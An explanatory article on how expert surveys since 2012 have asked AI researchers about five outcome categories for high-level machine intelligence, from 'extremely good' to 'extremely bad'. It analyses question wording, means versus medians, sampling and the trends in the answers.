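# Outcome categories in expert surveys and forecasting questions about AI's long-run impact

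## What are outcome categories, and how do surveys use them?

Outcome categories divide the possible long-run effects of advanced artificial intelligence into a few broad survey answers, such as "on balance good" or "extremely bad". Surveys have asked AI experts about such categories since 2012, usually to learn how likely they think each one is. The best-known question of this kind has five categories and comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The newest published answers to that question are from October 2023, long before today's AI systems.

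The five-category question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outdo human workers at everything. The question continues, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be ..." and ends, "Please answer by saying how probable you find the following kinds of impact ...". The five categories follow, with the answers of Ana, an invented researcher, in the right-hand column.

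| Category, with any example given on the form | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 25% |
| On balance bad | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

On the 2022 form, every field starts at 0%, and Ana enters numbers until the total shown below them reaches 100%. Only the two extreme categories come with an example, so she has to decide for herself what the three in the middle mean. She also has to decide how long "the long run" is, because the form gives no date. Optional boxes let respondents comment on how they read the question and which considerations mattered to them.

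*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 people answered a question nearly identical to ESPAI's. The survey website showed the running total of a respondent's percentages in green if it was 100% and in red otherwise. The survey explained its worst category as "existential catastrophe", while ESPAI gives human extinction as an example.

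### Assuming that HLMI will exist

The form gives the full definition above the question. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service, and they should "think feasibility, not adoption". So HLMI could exist while most firms still employed people, provided machines could do the work. But the definition covers every task, so AI that beat people at all office work but could not wire a house would not qualify.

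Müller and Bostrom set a lower threshold for HLMI, which had only to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Both surveys use the same abbreviation, but their respondents were imagining different machines, which matters when comparing the results.

The opening instruction makes the five-category question conditional, meaning that respondents give the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Ana's 5% is her probability of an extremely bad outcome *given* HLMI. The question is the same whether she expects HLMI in ten years or five centuries, or doubts that it will ever arrive. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, seven people ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, meaning they thought it would probably never exist. The outcome question they received still included the assumption that it would.

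Some researchers dislike questions that assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every AI researcher takes the eventual arrival of HLMI as given, and he argued that almost any answer to questions built on that assumption could be used to support alarming conclusions. His objection applies more to careless reporting than to the questions themselves. A respondent can say what would follow from HLMI without believing in it, much as an engineer can say what a flood would do to a bridge without expecting one. But a journalist who drops the "given HLMI" turns the respondent's answer into a different and usually stronger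 claim. Respondents who find the assumption absurd can say so only in the comment box.

Readers also cannot easily remove the condition by multiplying the published figures. AI Impacts asks respondents when HLMI will arrive, assuming that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", but the outcome question does not include that assumption. In 2023, some respondents also estimated the date of HLMI while others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

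### Three question formats

The five-category question is an allocation question, in which each respondent divides 100% probability among the categories. Surveys about AI also commonly use two other formats, and people often quote results from all three side by side as if they measured the same thing.

In a single-choice question, each respondent picks one category, and the results are the share of respondents who chose each category. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the full paper on the 2023 ESPAI, describes in its related work a poll of 216 computer science professors, who chose a label from "extremely optimistic" to "extremely pessimistic" for where AI will end up. In a larger survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 how AI's risks and benefits compare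 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

A stand-alone question asks for the probability of one outcome without listing other categories. ESPAI also includes questions of this kind. One begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and goes on to include similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. This question is not conditional on HLMI.

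Ana's beliefs look different in each format. In the allocation question, she puts 55% on the two good categories and 20% on the two bad ones, including 5% on the worst. If she had to choose just one of the five categories, she would probably pick "on balance good", her largest entry, and the survey would not record her 20% on bad outcomes. If a hundred people with exactly Ana's views took part, the single-choice results would show nobody choosing "extremely bad", while the allocation results would show an average of 5% for it.

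Her answer to the stand-alone question takes some arithmetic. Suppose that of her 5%, four points are for extinction or comparable disempowerment and one point is for other disasters. Suppose also that she gives HLMI a 75% chance of ever existing, and thinks that AI short of HLMI could not do this much harm. Then

P(extinction or similar) = 0.04 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.03,

and she should write 3%. Nothing about her view of the future has changed between the 5% and the 3%. (Few respondents will work it out so neatly, of course. Many presumably write down the first number that feels right.)

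Single-choice questions are also hard to answer for people whose views are split between extremes. Ana's views are moderate, but suppose a second invented researcher, Ben, puts 40% on "extremely good", 30% on "extremely bad" and 10% on each of the other three categories. It is unclear whether he should tick the most probable category or the one that best sums up his outlook. If he goes by probability, he ticks "extremely good" and is counted among the enthusiasts. His average view is much closer to the middle. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey with the same five categories, lists a numerical code beside each, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. On that scale Ben's average is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is closest to "more or less neutral", an outcome he thinks rather unlikely.

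A share of people and an average probability can be the same number but measure different things. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9%. The first figure is the share of researchers who hold a certain view of AI as a whole, while the second is the average of the chances that some 2,700 people gave to one kind of outcome. Most of those people found good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

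O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its framing reveals very little about their uncertainty or the diversity of their views. The example they quote is a stand-alone question, and the complaint is fair there, since a lone "5%" doesn't show what makes up the other 95%. It fits the allocation question less well, because Ana's spread over five categories records her uncertainty more fully than a single tick could. Neither format captures her reasons. To collect those, the London team asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most, and got 3,718 written replies.

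### Means, medians and the "5% of researchers"

Once hundreds of people have answered an allocation question, someone has to boil the answers down. Surveys use two kinds of average, and for "extremely bad" the two can lie far apart. Suppose five researchers give that category these probabilities:

0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 77 ÷ 5 = 15.4%. Most of the gap between them comes from the one person who answered 60%. If that person had answered 100%, the mean would be 23.4% and the median would still be 5%.

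The gap arises because answers can't fall below 0% but can rise far above 5%. Müller and Bostrom found the same kind of gap when they asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and the median answer was 2040 while the mean was 2081.

Both averages are valid summaries. The median describes a typical respondent and isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while the mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight, including the 60%. Each respondent's five numbers add up to 100%, so the five means do too, apart from rounding. The medians may not, because the middle answer for each category can come from a different person. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts reported medians that add up to only 75%. Before comparing two surveys, it helps to check which average each source uses. Müller and Bostrom gave means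 for their outcome question, whereas the best-known ESPAI figure, 5% for "extremely bad", is a median.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that this 5% is the probability given by the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and half gave 5% or less. The figure does not mean that 5% of researchers expect catastrophe. In the invented group of five, the median is 5%, yet one person in five (20%) thinks catastrophe more likely than not. If five out of a hundred researchers were certain of catastrophe and the other 95 ruled it out, 5% of researchers would expect catastrophe, but the median would be 0%.

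The median alone cannot show how many respondents are seriously worried, so readers also need the share whose estimates are at or above some threshold. In the 2022 wave, AI Impacts found that 9% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%, and nearly half gave it 10% or more.

Newspapers tend to make a different mistake. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording at least treats the 5% as a probability, but it attributes the middle respondent's view to the whole profession. Only one of the five invented researchers believes the chance is 5%.

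### Why the categories are so coarse

Questions with five broad outcome labels are quick to answer and easy to repeat. Müller and Bostrom wanted a high response rate, so they asked only a few questions with simple choices. AI Impacts estimated that its whole 2022 questionnaire, with dozens of other items in the pool, would take a typical respondent about 15 minutes. Measuring a change in opinion requires keeping the wording the same, as the Pew Research Center advises for surveys in general, and "on balance good" will not go out of date the way a question about a particular AI product would. According to its October 2025 *FAQ*, AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from wave to wave so that it can measure such changes.

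Respondents can also use the labels without agreeing on how the future will unfold. Ana may fear a dictatorship that runs on AI, and a colleague may fear machines that escape human control, but both can fill in the form without settling which is more plausible. As a result, two researchers can write the same 5% while picturing quite different futures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, telling Scientific American that it dwelt on human extinction without specifying a mechanism. However, a question that specified one would miss every respondent who had a different mechanism in mind.

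## What have AI researchers answered since 2012, and have their views changed?

In every survey since 2012 that has used the five-category question, AI researchers have rated good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while giving some probability to "extremely bad". Their optimism weakened between the 2019 survey and the summer of 2022, as the median probability for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%. It was still 10% in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and the newest data, although other summaries of the same answers changed considerably in between.

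| | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | Four groups of AI experts | Authors at two conferences | Authors at the same two conferences, plus the 2016 respondents | Half the authors at the same two conferences | Authors at six venues |
| Responded | 170 of 549 (31%) | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 524 of 2,652 (20%), plus 84 of 352 (24%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
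| Answered this question | no separate count | no separate count | 373 | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extremely good | mean 24% | median 20% | median 20% | median 10%, mean 24% | median 10%, mean 23% |
| On balance good | mean 28% | median 25% | median 27% | mean 26% | median 25%, mean 29% |
| More or less neutral | mean 17% | median 20% | median 16% | mean 18% | median 20%, mean 21% |
| On balance bad | mean 13% | median 10% | median 10% | mean 17% | median 15%, mean 18% |
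| Extremely bad | mean 18% | median 5% | median 2% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |

The two conferences are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML, both leading machine learning meetings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports only medians for the 2016 answers, and *Forecasting AI Progress* does the same for 2019. Müller and Bostrom gave only means. Means and medians are both available for 2022 and 2023, except that Grace and colleagues show the 2022 medians for the three middle outcomes as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers.

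The bottom row is easy to misread because it mixes means and medians. The fall from 18% in 2012–13 to 5% in 2016 compares a mean with a median. In 2022 a single set of answers produced a mean of 14% and a median of 5%, so most of the earlier drop could come from the change of average rather than from a decline in worry.

### Four groups in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom's overall figures also depend heavily on whom they invited. Two of their four groups had attended conferences that they organised or hosted: a 2011 meeting in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and a pair of Oxford meetings in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its risks. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. These are the mean answers of each group:

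| Group | Responses (rate) | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences | 72 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

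The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave "extremely bad" a higher probability than any other group did, which raised the overall mean. The mean for only the Greek members and the most-cited authors, weighted by number of responses, is (26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 55, or about 7%.

That 7% is probably the better number to compare with the later surveys, which invited people because they had published technical papers, not because they had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. It is close to the 9% of 2023, which undercuts the idea that researchers have become steadily less worried since 2012. But it is weak evidence, because it rests on 55 responses and nine in ten of the Greek members did not reply.

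### What changed in the wording

Müller and Bostrom put "existential catastrophe" in brackets after "extremely bad". By 2016 the wording in brackets was "e.g. human extinction". The new phrase is narrower, because an existential catastrophe can leave some people alive, but "e.g." makes extinction only one example of an extremely bad outcome. These two changes could shift answers in opposite directions, and no survey has compared the two versions on the same population.

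The good end of the scale also gained an example, "rapid growth in human flourishing", which Müller and Bostrom had not included. The questionnaire had it by 2019 at the latest. The 2016 paper gives no example for "extremely good", but it also shortens "more or less neutral" to "neutral", so the 2016 respondents may well have seen the longer label.

The surveys changed the level of AI that respondents had to imagine more than they changed the outcome labels. In 2016, ESPAI raised the required capability from Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" to every task. The 2019 team lowered it for new respondents, who had to imagine machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents who had taken part in 2016 got the 2016 definition again so that their answers would stay comparable.

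This gave the 2019 team a rough test of whether the definition matters. They converted each person's answers into a score from 2 to −2 and found no significant difference between people who had read one definition and people who had read the other. That is mildly reassuring, but only 84 of the respondents from 2016 replied, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

The surveys also differed in how they reminded respondents of the definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom defined it once, at the top of the questionnaire, and their outcome question referred back to "such HLMI". The question just before that one was about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, and Müller and Bostrom report the outcome answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Some respondents may therefore have been judging a more powerful machine than the one defined.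 The 2022 form repeats the definition directly above the outcome question. Such a reminder matters most to people who have not just been thinking about HLMI, such as the roughly three in ten respondents in 2023 who had instead been estimating when machines could take over every occupation.

The ESPAI waves from 2016 on used nearly the same questions, and the 2019 survey used similar ones. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) compared the 5% from 2022 with the 2% from 2019 but called the 2019 question "similar but non-identical".

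### Optimism fell between 2019 and 2022

Grace and colleagues compare 2016 with 2022 and conclude that researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic. In the 2019 survey, the median for "extremely good" was still 20%. Most of that survey's answers came in during September and October 2019, though the team sent some people a corrected form in March 2020 because of a technical error. If the 2019 and 2022 surveys are comparable, the median fell to 10% between the 2019 survey and August 2022.

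A median can exaggerate a change like this one. People like round numbers, so many answer 10% or 20% and few answer 14%. If the middle respondent is near the border between two popular answers, a small shift in opinion can make the median jump from one to the other. The 2016 mean would help as a check, but the 2016 paper doesn't report it.

The score from 2 to −2 offers another check, because it uses all five categories at once. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives an average of 0.52 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time). The scores for 2022 and 2023 follow from the published means. For 2022 the sum is

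2 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.26 + 0 × 0.18 − 1 × 0.17 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.29,

and for 2023 it is 0.39. Rounding in the published means could shift either figure by about 0.03 at most. So the average researcher went from roughly midway between "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" to a point clearly nearer neutral, and then came part of the way back. A gap of 0.07 between 2016 and 2019 was already near the usual threshold for significance. A gap of 0.30 between 2019 and 2022, in samples of similar size, is very unlikely to be luck of the draw.

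The 2012–13 groups fit this pattern if we again count only the technical ones. The most-cited authors score 0.51 and the Greek members 0.67, similar to the researchers' scores in 2016 and 2019. The whole 2012–13 sample scores 0.27, lower than any later survey, because the Thessaloniki and Oxford groups were more pessimistic.

Answers to another ESPAI question moved in the same direction. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. This is limited evidence that views changed, because the same people answered both questions. If more worried researchers had been more willing to take part in 2022, both numbers would have moved even if no one's views had changed.

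The totals for good and bad outcomes look stable. Respondents gave the two good categories an average combined probability of 52% in 2012–13, 50% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. They gave the two bad categories 31%, 31% and 27%.

### Why the medians add up to 75%

The 2019 medians (20, 27, 16, 10 and 2) and the 2023 medians each add up to 75%, and the 2016 medians add up to 80%. Medians taken separately for each outcome need not total 100%, even though each respondent's probabilities did.

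The medians add up to less than 100% because respondents concentrate their probability in different categories. Suppose five researchers each give 60% to a different category and 10% to each of the other four. Each category then gets four answers of 10% and one of 60%, so its median is 10% and its mean is 20%. Across the five categories, the medians add up to 50% and the means to 100%.

Real answers are less tidy, but most categories still have many small numbers and a few large ones, which raise the mean without changing the median. In the 2023 figures, the mean exceeds the median by 13 points for "extremely good", 4 for "on balance good", 1 for neutral, 3 for "on balance bad" and 4 for "extremely bad", which accounts for all 25 missing points. More than half of the gap comes from "extremely good", where a minority of strong optimists gave much higher numbers than the typical respondent.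 The 2019 paper gives no means for this question, so its gap can't be broken down this way, though the cause must be the same.

Adding medians is a mistake. The 2023 medians for the two bad categories sum to 20%, but researchers gave those categories a combined 27% on average.

### "Extremely bad": a steady median and a moving mean

The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but other measures changed. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents giving this outcome at least 50% tripled from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

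An invented group of nine shows how the mean can fall while the median stays put:

- Before: 0, 0, 1, 3, **5**, 10, 15, 32, 60
- After: 0, 0, 1, 3, **5**, 10, 12, 20, 30

The mean drops from 14% to 9%, as it did in the survey, while the median, the fifth of the nine answers, stays at 5%. Only the three most worried people changed their minds, and that can't affect the median unless one of their answers falls below 5%.

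Between 2016 and 2022, the share of very worried respondents, those who answered at least 50%, rose by six percentage points. If these additional people would otherwise have answered 5%, their change alone added at least 0.06 × 45 = 2.7 points to the mean and nothing to the median.

Respondents' preference for round numbers also helped keep the median steady. Grace reported that in 2022, 25% of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had chosen 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. By 2023 opinion had shifted downwards, but the median was still 5%. That year, 38% gave 10% or more, 42% gave less than 5%, and the remaining fifth gave 5% or slightly more.

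The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be explained by chance in who replied, since the margin of error is about four points either way for a sample of 559 and about two for a sample of 2,704. The timing is odd, however, because the 2022 wave closed a few months before the launch of ChatGPT, and the 2023 wave followed a year of rapid progress and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers. Between the two waves, researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. They expected HLMI sooner but gave it a lower chance of ending terribly. These results are surprising but compatible, since the outcome question assumes HLMI whenever it comes.

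### Are the samples comparable?

No published result tracks the same people's answers to this question over time. The 2019 team wrote to everyone who had responded in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, but it pooled their answers to the outcome question with everyone else's. A change between surveys can therefore mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied.

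Turnover is a serious possibility because many AI researchers are early in their careers. The median career among the 2016 respondents was six years, so many of the researchers invited in 2022 would not have been publishing in 2016. Newcomers also appear slightly more worried. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those who had spent ten or more years in their current field and 48% of those who had spent twenty or more. Grace and colleagues describe the effect of seniority as small, but it is large enough for a wave of new entrants to raise the average a little without anyone becoming more worried.

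ESPAI expanded from two venues to six in 2023, which raises a similar doubt. It added ICLR (another machine learning conference), AAAI and IJCAI (two broader AI conferences), and the journal JMLR. The organisers checked the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. However, the detailed comparison they published covers only forecasts of dates, where the two groups differ by about three months on HLMI, and not the outcome question.

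Simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose the NeurIPS and ICML authors had not changed since 2022 and still gave "extremely bad" a mean of 14%. For the whole sample to average 9%, the other 42% of participants would have had to average about 2%:

0.58 × 14 + 0.42 × 2 ≈ 9.

Researchers at neighbouring conferences are unlikely to differ that much, since many of them publish at several. The wider pool of researchers may have contributed to the fall, but it can't plausibly explain all of it.

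Respondents who left the survey early are a bigger concern. In 2022, only 73% finished, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcome question, although it was meant for everyone. In 2023, 95% finished, and everyone who saw the outcome question, the only one they could not skip, answered it. If the people who dropped out in 2022 were less concerned about AI than those who continued, the 2022 figures were too high, and part of the apparent fall since then comes from the higher completion rate.

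If all 179 missing people had answered 0% in 2022, which is an unrealistic extreme, that year's mean would have been 14 × 559 ÷ 738 = 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. The share giving at least 10% would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. The change from 2022 to 2023 is therefore less certain than the sample sizes suggest. The earlier loss of optimism is better supported, because the median for "extremely good" was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, and almost nobody dropped out in 2023.

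### The researchers who did not reply

The share of invited authors who responded to ESPAI has fallen with each wave, from 21% to 17% to 15%. AI Impacts argues that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that put the expected rate at around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. But a normal response rate can still give a biased result if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

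The organisers tried to keep opinions about risk from influencing who took part. They wrote to each author individually, described the 2023 topic only as "the future of AI progress", sent at least four reminders and paid $50. They decided to pay everyone after paid invitations got a substantially higher response in a pilot. The invitation could still have hinted at the survey's interest in risk, since it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction wasn't mentioned before the third.

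For the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys, the organisers also compared respondents with non-respondents on background traits such as citation record. The 2016 respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents (2,741 on average against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The 2016 paper calls such differences small, but the citation gap seems larger than that. In 2019, respondents again had weaker citation records, and a larger share of them worked in academia. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the typical invitee.

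These gaps matter only if the missing groups would have answered differently. They apparently would have answered similarly for "extremely bad", which had a 2023 median of 5% in both industry and academia, and among people who had studied in Asia and in North America. Answers for the good categories differed a little. The median for "extremely good" was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and it was 15% among people who had studied in Asia and 10% among those who had studied in North America. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, so a representative sample might have given slightly more hopeful answers, with the same median for "extremely bad".

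None of these comparisons measures how worried respondents were, which is the trait critics care about. For that, AI Impacts relies on a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" at least 5% and were excluded, (57.8 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7 = 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. This is a strong argument against the charge that committed worriers produced the 5% median. It is much weaker for the mean of 9%, which a few dozen people answering 60% or 80% could raise noticeably.

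Some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. AI Impacts tried to measure this in the 2024 wave by providing a link where people who declined could explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this is, and AI Impacts lists non-response among the survey's remaining weaknesses. As a better test, it suggests paying some invitees far more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change.

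### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts had apparently not released the results of its 2024 survey by early December 2026. When AlexChalk asked on an online forum in July 2025 for something more recent than the 2023 survey (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" that October. In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used the 2023 survey for AI researchers' forecast of HLMI.

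The newest five-category answers are three years and two months old, and AI researchers gave them less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Their 5% estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome is therefore best reported in the past tense, with its date.

There are hints that opinion has changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of the 675 respondents asked about the pace of progress said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to show whether opinion changed between the surveys. A preference for slowing down also cannot be converted into a probability for any outcome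 category, since a researcher can think a good outcome is likely and still want more time to make it more likely.

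## What do respondents mean by "extremely bad" and "extremely good"?

Researchers who answer the five-category question have to decide for themselves where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins. The form gives human extinction and rapid growth in human flourishing as examples of the two extremes, but no boundary for either. Some respondents might count a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people as extremely bad, while those who take extinction as the standard might not.

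Grace added questions about extinction to the 2022 survey because the level of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", as she wrote that August. The answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of disasters on the scale of extinction, although the evidence is weaker than it appears.

### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts asked two of the new questions in 2022 and added another in 2023. All three begin "What probability do you put on", and all three are about the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the time limit:

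- **Basic question:** the cause is "future AI advances".
- **Loss-of-control question:** the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- **100-year question:** the same as the basic question, with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

In 2023 each respondent got one of the three questions at random, and about half got the basic one. Everyone was also meant to answer the five-category question, so nearly every respondent judged outcomes of this kind twice. The last row of the table shows the "extremely bad" results for comparison.

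| | Answers, 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues are inconsistent about what the last column means. In one passage they write that these respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but in the abstract, summary and chart they write at least 10%. The difference matters because 10% was a common answer. The median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had answered above 10%. So the shares must include everyone who answered exactly 10%.

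### How much of "extremely bad" is extinction?

The median answers to a question about extinction and its equivalents were 5% or 10%. They should have been much lower if respondents had been using "extremely bad" mostly for lesser disasters, such as mass unemployment or a long war. Grace and colleagues infer that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined might have involved extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace had already reached much the same view from the 2022 results, writing that the older figures were "not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes".

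In 2022 the means supported this inference as well as the medians did, with 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the basic question. In 2023 the medians still matched, but the means were 9% and 16.2%, respectively. The 2023 means are odd because a category that contains extinction and other disasters can't be less likely than extinction and its equivalents alone.

Few researchers can have thought AI weaker than HLMI was dangerous enough to explain the gap. Only the five-category question assumes HLMI, so weaker AI that wiped out humanity before HLMI arrived would count only in the basic question. If a respondent gives HLMI a 75% chance of ever existing and puts 9% on "extremely bad" if it does, futures with HLMI contribute at most 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 points to their answer to the basic question. To reach 16.2%, the other 9.45 points must come from the 25% of futures without HLMI, so AI would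 have to cause a catastrophe in 9.45 ÷ 25 = 38% of those.

The change between the two waves is also hard to reconcile with the inference. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points, while the mean for the basic question rose by half a point. If the category mostly stood for extinction, both means should have fallen. Only 149 people answered the basic question in 2022, but the margin of error on the change is about four points either way, so a five-point fall would probably have shown up. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, which may have affected how people filled in the five categories.

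In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts says that uncertainty about what experts had in mind is one of the survey's most serious limitations. It had worded the new questions more broadly than "human extinction" because it was interested in any scenario that would effectively end humanity, including ones with survivors. As a result, nobody can tell how much of each answer is for literal extinction. AI Impacts sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. The FAQ gives no count of those comments, so it is unclear how many respondents had other harms in mind.

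The surveys therefore give moderate support to the claim that "extremely bad" mostly means extinction or something comparably final, but very little to the claim that it means everyone dying. The press has sometimes reported the results in the second way. For example, a Gizmodo caption said answers to the loss-of-control question were about human extinction and didn't mention disempowerment.

Careful readers can also mislabel the outcome. In her 2022 post, Grace called it "x-risk" (existential risk) when reporting one question and "human extinction" when reporting the other, although both questions used the same wording for it. A reader commented that the higher figure for x-risk had seemed unsurprising at first, since x-risk is the broader category.

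### A narrower question with higher answers

The question about humans losing control of AI and this causing a catastrophe had a higher median than the basic question in both waves, 10% against 5%. The basic question's answers ought to be at least as high, because it also covers catastrophes in which AI stays under human control. For example, a terrorist group could use an obedient AI to design a virus, or a dictator could use one to subdue everyone else permanently. AI Impacts noted that the more specific event is "necessarily less probable".

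No respondent saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 result might be noise from comparing different random groups, or might reflect the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Grace added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few respondents could have moved it from one to the other.

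The means are a better test of the noise explanation. In 2022 they were 4.8 points apart, a gap that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time in groups that small. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, but almost 2,000 people answered one question or the other. Individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 23 points for the basic question and 26 for the loss-of-control question. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a gap that chance would produce, is therefore

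√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The observed gap is about 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce one so large less than 1% of the time. With the same pattern in both waves, noise is no longer a good explanation. (A respondent could insist that a human failure to control AI is not an "AI advance" causing anything, but that is a strained reading.)

Respondents gave a mean probability of 14.4% to a catastrophe within 100 years and 16.2% to one at any time. The first should not be higher than the second, because the second includes catastrophes within 100 years. The small difference suggests that respondents put most of the risk within the next hundred years.

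So changing the stated cause can raise the average answer by about a fifth even when the outcome stays the same. It is therefore risky to treat matching medians as proof that two questions are about the same thing. Nor can one answer be subtracted from another to find how much of the probability of "extremely bad" belongs to lesser harms, which in 2023 would give 9 − 16.2 = −7.2%.

### Good or bad compared with what?

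To answer the form's question about the "overall impact" of HLMI, respondents need to know what to compare the future with. An impact is normally the difference something makes, which suggests comparing the future with the same period in a world without HLMI. But "rapid growth in human flourishing" suggests a comparison with life today. Some people who study AI risk use a more demanding baseline, the best future that humanity could have had.

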